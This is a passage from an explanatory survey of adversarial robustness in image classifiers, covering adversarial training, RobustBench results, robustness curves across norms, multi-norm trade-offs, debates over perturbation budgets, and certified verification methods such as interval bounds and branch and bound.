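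To counter collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. His one-step method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it. The method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

The risk also depends on whether training starts from a pretrained network. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that FGSM training from scratch collapsed at a budget of 8/255 on a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Training was stable at every tested budget below 24/255 when it started from a pretrained network and adjusted only the bias terms.

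### Robust overfitting

Networks trained on PGD examples gradually overfit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for a network trained with ten-step PGD. The network's robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines for the rest of training, while its loss on training images keeps falling. It is learning to resist attacks on the images it has seen, but that resistance carries over less and less to new ones.

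Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, attribute the problem to the min-max formulation itself and propose giving the attacker and the trainer different objectives instead of a single shared loss. Most researchers have kept the formulation and tried to reduce the problem by stopping training early, averaging the weights, or perturbing the weights during training. Using more data has been the most effective remedy so far.

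### From 44% to 75%

RobustBench makes it possible to follow the progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These entries, from its April 2026 list, mark the main steps:

| Year | What was new | Network | No attack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
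| 2020 | Extra photographs, larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The numbers in a network's name give its depth in layers and its width as a multiple of a standard design. TRADES replaces the loss on attacked images with two terms:

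$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\text{KL}\left(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\right)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the predicted probabilities under attack. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Training with this loss gave a score nine points higher than the 2018 entry with the same type of network, though the loss may not account for all of the gain. An entry that stopped ordinary PGD training early reached 53.42% with a wider network.

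Extra data made a similar difference. In a 2020 study, WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% robust accuracy without extra photographs and 65.87% with them. Larger networks also did better. In a 2021 study with a million synthetic images, robust accuracy rose from 56.66% for a small network to 60.73% for WideResNet-28-10 and 64.20% for WideResNet-70-16. Moving up to WideResNet-106-16 added only 0.4 points.

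The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. These images help a surprising amount, given that the models need no photographs beyond the CIFAR-10 training set. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one network on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Its accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 56.9% after training on real images only, 73.6% on synthetic images only, and 73.8% on a mixture that was nine-tenths synthetic. Pan and Yao warn that very large synthetic sets may blur the distinction between training and test images and so inflate the scores.

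Wu and colleagues also scored higher than the 73.71% network that led the April 2026 list. Their largest vision transformer reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% without an attack. RobustBench does not list it, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the 73.71% network first in June. Scale accounts for most of the improvement. Their smaller transformer scored 71.31% under AutoAttack. Using a larger network raised the score to 72.17%, and training the smaller one three times as long raised it to 72.52%. The 74.97% score came from the larger network trained for five times the original length.

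Accuracy under attack is lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten, the leading network on RobustBench scores 75.22% without an attack and 42.66% under the strongest known attack.

### A forecast ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the 73.71% network, asked how far this route could lead. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For images of perfect quality, one of these is

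$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder.

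They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. They put human performance at about the same level, and estimated that reaching it would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. Their own best network, which sorts small images into ten classes, took a little over 10²¹ operations.

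The forecast deserves caution because it extrapolates over nearly nine orders of magnitude from one dataset and one family of networks. Better training methods could also change the constants. The forecast is more convincing as an argument that scale alone won't be enough than as an estimate of the ceiling.

### Attacks that also mislead people

The researchers then looked at the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. The people averaged about 64% accuracy, and each did at least 21% worse than on the original photographs. If they had classified all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

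The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. A change of 8/255 can apparently make a blurry horse look like another animal, at least when the attacker computes the change from a robust network. Removing the invalid images raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

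There were only three raters, and they had a stake in the result because they came from the team that built the network. The agreement with the forecast could also be a coincidence. But the finding affects what the benchmark measures. People usually justify a budget of 8/255 by saying that it doesn't change an image's true label. If it does change the label of about 7% of test images, a network that saw exactly what people see would score about 93%, and a score of 100% would suggest a problem.

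### The cost in ordinary accuracy

PGD training lowered the ordinary accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network by almost eight points. Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate the same design is after ordinary training, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected such figures for the networks on RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks were on average 7.59 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The gap was 8.52 points on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. More than half of the comparisons in the study used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact design, but on CIFAR-10 the exact matches gave nearly the same gap (7.92 points).

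There is a good argument that some loss of accuracy is inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues showed that fragile features carry real information about the class, so a network that has to ignore them has less information to use. Robust networks also seem to be less confident. Salvatore and colleagues report typical confidence of 60% to 70% on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95% or more for many ordinary networks.

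Since 2018, accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack have risen together, which is evidence against a fixed trade-off between them. Larger networks and more data explain much of the rise, but not all of it. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a classifier to match the internal features of a diffusion model as well as to resist attacks. Without synthetic images, this raised ordinary accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.27% to 57.71%. With 50 million synthetic images and a vision transformer, both rose by less, to 95.13% and 72.03%. Even β, the setting in TRADES that is supposed to trade ordinary accuracy for accuracy under attack, can fail to do so. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6, ordinary accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and accuracy under attack also fell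 slightly.

The budget itself also allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust on most photographs. A classifier can be right about two images of different classes, and everything within ε of them, unless their allowed regions overlap. The regions overlap only if the images differ by no more than 2ε in every colour value. At 8/255 that is 16 steps out of 255, and a photograph of a cat and one of a dog normally differ by far more than that in at least one value. A boundary that separates the regions therefore probably exists for nearly every pair of test images. Current networks have trouble learning it from the data available, which would explain why training on more data has reduced the loss of accuracy.

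## What does a score at one budget and one norm leave out?

The network that ranks first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks scores 73.71% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. That score alone isn't enough to tell how accurate the network would be at 4/255 or 12/255, or against an attacker who changes a few pixels by a large amount.

### Robustness curves

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed measuring robustness at every budget and plotting the result. Their curve shows the error rate, but most later work plots accuracy. Let d_i be the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify image i, with d_i = 0 if the network is wrong without an attack. The robustness–perturbation curve is then

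$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[d_i>\varepsilon\right]$$

Robust accuracy can be plotted as a function of ε. Minimum-norm attacks estimate the distance d_i from each input to its nearest adversarial example. Because they can overestimate this distance, the measured curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as is the robust accuracy measured with any attack.

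Suppose that two models classify five images correctly, and that these are the true distances in units of 1/255:

| Image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 |
| 5 | 13 | 22 |

Counting the distances above each budget gives the two curves:

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4/255 | 80% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 80% | 40% |
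| 12/255 | 20% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 40% |

At a budget of 8/255, model A is twice as accurate as model B, but at 12/255 model B is more accurate. A benchmark with a single budget would include only one of these results.

Which network is most accurate under attack can depend on the budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compares four small CIFAR-10 networks made more robust by different methods. The network with ordinary adversarial training was the most accurate at a budget of 1/255, with 62%, and the least accurate at 8/255, with 8%. Another network's accuracy fell from 57% to 27% between the same two budgets. Of 22 robustness papers from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget.

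A single budget can also distort training. If a method pushes decision boundaries just past the chosen ε, the network scores well at that budget but fails at slightly larger ones. Risse and colleagues found a possible sign of this in two networks trained at ε = 0.1, whose robustness curves changed slope at about that value.

### Thirty networks under four norms

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues measured whole curves for 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They used 1,000 images per network and four norms: ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts how many values change.

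The attack frontier is a curve built from the smallest harmful change that any attack run found for each image. The runs used an initial pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, some with random restarts and searches towards particular wrong labels. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the network.

Running the whole pool takes many queries, so they built ensembles of attacks that use fewer. A greedy algorithm repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack offered the largest improvement per query, and they saved the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They chose the ensembles using 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13.

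Their Attack Optimality Index measures how close an attack comes to the frontier. It is the area between the line of ordinary accuracy and the attack's curve, divided by the area between that line and the frontier, with both areas measured up to the budget where the frontier reaches zero. In the invented example, suppose model A's distances are the frontier. They average 9.2, and the curve reaches zero at 13. An attack that needs 12 instead of 10 on image 3 averages 9.6, so its index is (13 − 9.6)/(13 − 9.2), or 89%.

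The 12,000-query ensembles compared with AutoAttack as follows on the 13 test networks:

| Norm | Ensemble at least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the usual budget | Average accuracy left at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

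The ensembles had more queries than AutoAttack, which used at most about 7,000 on any of these networks. The ℓ2 result doesn't depend on this advantage, because the 4,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 curves. The largest difference at the usual ℓ2 budget was on an ImageNet network, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under an ensemble. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack is still slightly better at the budget most people use it for.

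The whole-curve comparison is less exact because AutoAttack gives a score for only one budget at a time. The researchers ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. An index near 100% means only that an attack comes close to the best of this pool. Every attack in the pool follows gradients, and the researchers warn that the results are unreliable for defences that mask gradients.

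Even the ensemble that uses the least compute can rule out a weak defence. More queries can only lower a measured curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is below an older network's curve after 12,000, further attacks on the new network can't raise its curve to the older one's.

### How much do the rankings change?

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks by AutoAttack score at each of the ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two.

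These shifts in rank can come from small changes in score. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, five CIFAR-10 networks scored between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a change of two points can move a network several places. But some reversals are much larger. A network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together scored 58.9% at the usual ℓ2 budget, while one trained only against ℓ∞ changes scored 70.3%. At larger budgets, the first network was ahead.

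Under ℓ∞, the paper reports only one pair of networks whose ranking reversed beyond the usual budget. These were ImageNet networks that scored 54.1% and 45.3% at 4/255.

Scionis and colleagues propose a Defense Optimality Index to rank defences without choosing a budget. The index divides the area under each network's curve by the area under the curve of a hypothetical ideal model, which is as robust on each image as the best network in the collection for that image. The area under a curve equals the average of the distances d_i. In the invented example, the averages are 9.2 for model A, 11 for model B and 12.4 for the ideal model. Model A gets 74% and model B gets 89%, although model A is far more accurate at 8/255.

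The index still reflects a choice to give every budget equal weight, including budgets large enough to change what an image shows. A few images with very large distances can outweigh many with small ones. The index also depends on which other networks are in the collection.

For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, ranking the networks by index instead of by their score at 8/255 moves none of them by more than two places. The new leader scored 66.7% at 8/255, compared with 67.9% for the network it overtook, but its index is 87.7% against 83.8%. It must therefore be ahead at some other budgets, so their curves also cross. The usual ℓ∞ score is a fairly good guide to how these networks rank at other ℓ∞ budgets, but a poor guide to how they rank under other norms. The network with the highest ℓ∞ index came 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

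### What the usual budgets allow

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, as Croce and Hein (2021) note in *Mind the Box*. A change that reaches a corner of the ℓ∞ ball has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of 8/255 × 3072, or about 96. These are 3.5 and 8 times the usual budgets. But the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets permit much larger changes to individual values:

| Budget | Largest change to one value, on the 0–255 scale | Change if spread evenly over all values |
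|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 127.5 | 2.3 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 255 | 1 |

None of the three regions contains another. Göpfert and colleagues point out that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of a change are never smaller than its ℓ∞ norm, so a model that withstands attacks within an ℓ∞ budget also withstands attacks within ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets of the same size. This helps little in practice, because robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ2 norm of 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget.

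A linear unit shows why a model can be robust under one norm and fragile under another. The largest shift in its score is ε times a different norm of the weights in each case, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the dual norm. It is the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞, the ordinary length of the weight vector for ℓ2, and the largest single weight for ℓ1. Compare the earlier unit, which has 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, with a unit that has one weight of 1 and ignores every other input:

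| Budget | Shift with many small weights | Shift with one large weight |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 0.12 | up to 1 |

If a shift of 0.3 is enough to change the prediction, the first unit fails only under ℓ∞ and the second fails only under ℓ1 and ℓ2.

The valid pixel range also affects ℓ1 attacks. Without it, the best change under the linear approximation would use the whole budget of 12 on the value with the steepest gradient. No value can move by more than 1, so the attacker pushes the most sensitive values to 0 or 1 in turn until the budget runs out. For random images, this changes more than 24 values on average. Croce and Hein found that earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD handled the range badly and overestimated robustness.

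Scionis and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show how much the choice of norm matters for trained networks. These are the accuracies left by their 12,000-query ensembles:

| Network trained against | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| ℓ2 changes (ResNet-18) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 changes | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ0 changes | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
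| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The first two networks have the same design and come from the same research group, so they make the fairest comparison. The ℓ∞-trained network is 13 points better under ℓ∞ but 39 points worse under ℓ1.

### Can one network resist several kinds of change?

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1, and one strong feature x₀ usually equals y. There are also many weakly informative features, each with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

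With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, the sum of the weak features for an image with label +1 averages 200 and has a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₀ from 1 to −1 but can barely affect this sum. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04, an attacker can lower every weak feature by 0.04, which brings the average sum down to −200, but can barely affect x₀.

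Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't protect a classifier from both attacks. Suppose the ℓ1 attacker flips x₀ on examples labelled +1, while the ℓ∞ attacker raises all the weak features on examples labelled −1. In both sets, x₀ now usually equals −1 and the weak features average +0.02. The two sets follow exactly the same distribution but have opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The classifier's average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%.

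Real images are less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training against several attacks at once. In the "max" method, the trainer attacks each image in every way and trains on the most harmful result. In the "avg" method, the trainer uses all the results. On CIFAR-10 they used budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255, or about 7.8, for ℓ1:

| Training | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Either attack |
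|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

In the last column, an image counts only if the network withstands both attacks on it. Without a trade-off, one network could have reached 66.2%, so learning to resist both attacks lowered the score by about five points. The drop was larger on MNIST. Separate networks kept 91.1% accuracy under ℓ∞, 78.5% under ℓ1 and 71.8% under ℓ2, but the best combined network withstood all three attacks on only 52.4% of images. This was partly because it had learned to mask its gradients during training, which made the ℓ1 and ℓ2 training attacks ineffective.

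An attacker can also mix types of change. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one type for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes helped the attacker less, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Summary scores from papers on training for several norms aren't always comparable. *S2O* (2026) uses "union accuracy" for the share of images that survive all of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, while *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ scores. The average can be much higher than the share of images that survive both attacks.

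### Do norm budgets match what people see and attackers do?

Researchers originally justified small budgets by saying that people would hardly notice the changes, but norms measure differences in pixel values, which is not how people compare images. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible but produces a large change in any of these norms, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Tramèr and Boneh's rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels reduced the accuracy of their ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network to 8.9%.

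Sharma and Chen made this objection to the MNIST contest in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*. They used an attack that keeps the ℓ1 norm low to compute adversarial examples on three undefended networks, then tried the examples on Mądry and colleagues' network. At one setting, 99.6% of the examples fooled it. Some pixels changed by almost the full range, but the total change per image averaged 58. PGD needed ε = 0.8 and an average total change of 271 to fool the network as often. Sharma and Chen argue that their examples look less distorted, but they judged this from sample images and did not test it on viewers.

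Studies with viewers support the same conclusion. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested people on small image changes and advises against using pixel norms to define "small". It also found that 27 of 32 widely cited papers had used such norms, about half of the 27 because earlier papers had. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), the rate at which people chose images with added noise fell from 49.7% to 33.2% as the noise's ℓ∞ norm increased. For attacks that altered colour or texture, a larger ℓ∞ norm made no significant difference.

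A budget can also be large enough to allow changes to the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits by hand within an ℓ∞ budget so that people would read them as different digits. They succeeded for 26% of images at ε = 0.3 and 88% at ε = 0.4. They then tested a network for which 87% of test predictions were correct and certified not to change within ε = 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade images. The certificate was valid, but the behaviour it guaranteed was wrong for these images, because the network kept giving the old label after the digit had changed.

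A perfect distance measure, one that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, is provably as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A better measure than ℓ∞ may well exist, but it is unlikely to remove the problem.

Gilmer and colleagues' main complaint is that they found no convincing case of a real system whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change to a given input. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. A spammer writes a message from scratch, and people who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture has been cropped. Other researchers have fooled image recognition with stickers on signs and specially made glasses, but these are plainly visible. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that a sign detector that is more robust to tiny changes is worth having if it makes more mistakes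 on ordinary signs.

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets are highly limited and don't match real threats perfectly. They still defend these budgets because a precise set of allowed changes makes claims of robustness testable. They add that a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, similarly call robustness within a norm ball necessary but not sufficient, and say it makes quantitative comparisons possible. They note that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

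The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly answering different questions. A norm budget is useful for comparing training methods and exposing faulty defences, as the corrected scores on RobustBench show. Robustness within the ball is weak evidence that a deployed system is secure, since a real attacker can use inputs outside it. The claim that this robustness is necessary holds only while the budget is too small to change the true label. This condition is doubtful for MNIST at 0.3, and false for many digits at 0.4 and for the CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid at 8/255.

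## What can be proved about every perturbation within a budget?

Attacks can only give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound. It is the share of test images for which there is a proof, called a certificate, that the network classifies the image correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

A failed proof, like a failed attack, leaves open whether an image is robust, because the method of proof may be too weak to show that it is. A verifier is software that searches for these proofs. A complete verifier also finds a harmful change whenever one exists, so with enough time it can determine whether each image is robust.

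Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and provability don't always go together. The distance from an image to a linear classifier's boundary is easy to calculate, but it may be tiny. A deep network may be very hard to fool even though nobody has a practical way to prove it. A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, even if the prediction is wrong, so certified accuracy counts only correct predictions.

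### Interval bounds

The simplest method replaces each input value with the range it can take, then works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. Suppose a network has two inputs a and b, both equal to 0.5, and the budget is 0.1. Each input can then lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Let the first layer compute

$$h_1=a+b,\qquad h_2=a-b$$

The value of h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the next layer computes h₁ − h₂, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and an upper bound of 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. But h₁ − h₂ equals 2b, so the true range is 0.8 to 1.2. The bounds are too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same inputs. For h₁ to be 0.8, both inputs must be 0.4, and then h₂ is 0 instead of the 0.2 used in the lower bound.

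If the network is correct whenever h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.7, it is robust for this budget, but the intervals can't prove it. Any proof based on the intervals is valid, because the calculated range always contains the true one. In a deep network, the excess width grows from layer to layer, and the final ranges are often too wide to prove anything.

### Linear bounds and branching

A verifier can get tighter bounds by expressing each unit as a linear function of the inputs, which would give exactly 2b in this example. The difficulty is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and so is not linear. If its input y lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the verifier can enclose the ReLU between two straight lines:

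$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,y\;\le\;\max(y,0)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l)$$

Suppose that the network's output is z = h₁ − max(h₂, 0), and that the prediction is correct whenever z exceeds 0.75. With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, the upper line is 0.5h₂ + 0.1. Substituting it gives

$$z\;\ge\;a+b-0.5(a-b)-0.1\;=\;0.5a+1.5b-0.1\;\ge\;0.7$$

This is still not enough, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If h₂ is negative or zero, the ReLU outputs 0 and z = a + b, which is at least 0.8. If h₂ is positive, the ReLU outputs h₂ and z = 2b, which is also at least 0.8. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the proof is complete.

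| Method | Lowest value of z that it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.6 |
| Linear bounds | 0.7 |
| Linear bounds and one split | 0.8 |
| True minimum | 0.8 |

This combination is called branch and bound. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided ReLUs could produce more than a billion, but the verifier drops a case as soon as the linear bounds settle it. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, also uses gradient ascent to adjust the lines and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

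### The complexity of exact verification

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a harmful change exists is NP-complete, a result that Brau and colleagues credit to Guy Katz and colleagues. Anyone can quickly check a proposed harmful change, but a method that quickly decided every case would also quickly solve every other problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling and logic puzzles.

A benchmark described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, makes the connection concrete by turning logic problems into ReLU networks. In the problem 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each variable so as to satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can detect whether a choice breaks this clause:

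$$\max(0,\;x_2-x_1-x_3)$$

The result is 1 if x₂ is true and the other two are false, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the sum of all such units from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only when the choice satisfies every clause. Two more units per variable can detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that can always determine whether the output reaches 1 can therefore solve 3-SAT.

Exact verification is NP-complete, so no method can do it in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. This does not prove that exact verification must take exponential time, and little follows from it about the networks people want to verify. Two of the competition's entrants, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT, solved all 100 of these logic problems, with up to 100 variables each.

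### What verifiers can prove in practice

The 2026 competition's main track had 3,373 problems from areas such as image recognition, aircraft collision avoidance and malware detection. Each consisted of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. These were the four highest-placed of 13 verifiers:

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
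| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

One entrant, SuperSimple, ran PGD and then tried linear bounds without branching. On 1,080 sentence-classification problems, its PGD attack found all 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found. Its linear bounds proved only 161 of the remaining 418 cases safe, while α,β-CROWN proved them all safe. Most of the difficulty on these problems was in proving that no counterexample existed.

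People propose problems that verifiers have some chance of solving, so the winner's 94% success rate doesn't mean that it could certify 94% of images for any network. To assemble a harder set, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image networks specifically for certification and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the runs ended without an answer. The competition used 60 of these problems, most of which had taken more than 100 seconds or had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them and Vibecheck solved 33.

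Unfinished runs can distort comparisons between networks. These are Kaulen's results for two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, with the highest robust accuracy that the unfinished runs leave possible:

| Network | Certified accuracy | Unfinished | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the other network's, but it may still be more robust. Running the verifier longer can raise certified accuracy, so the results of proofs, like those of attacks, depend on search effort.

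The wrong answers in the competition show that a certificate depends on the software that produced it. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another entrant finds a counterexample. One set of problems tests for false proofs with planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the real network runs on a computer that rounds, so the two can disagree very close to a decision boundary. As a long-term remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring verifiers to output their proofs.

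### Training networks for certification

Ordinary adversarial training makes networks harder to fool but not easy to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, and it kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They then ran α,β-CROWN for 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images, and it certified none. The sample is small, and at that accuracy AutoAttack would break about six of the ten images, so only about four could have been certified.

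Certified training makes proofs easier by including the bounds in the training loss. The trainer propagates intervals through the network, calculates the worst loss that they allow, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This worst loss is never lower than the true maximum over the budget, whereas PGD gives a loss that is never higher. Many recent methods combine the two:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

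Surprisingly, training with tighter linear bounds usually gives worse results than training with looser interval bounds. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the tighter bounds making the loss less continuous and harder to minimise.

Melis and colleagues changed the attack term. They trained a new network so that its predictions on attacked images matched those of the adversarially trained network on clean ones, and kept the interval term to make proofs possible. The result appears below with a small network from 2020 that RobustBench lists:

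| CIFAR-10 network, ε = 8/255 | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| PGD training, 2026 | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Certified training with the PGD network as teacher, 2026 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

For the 2020 network, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by only 0.4 percentage points, or about 40 of the 10,000 test images, so its true robust accuracy is known to within that margin. But the network misclassifies more than half of unperturbed photographs. The 2026 network is nine points more accurate on unperturbed images, but its certified accuracy is only 3.6 points higher.

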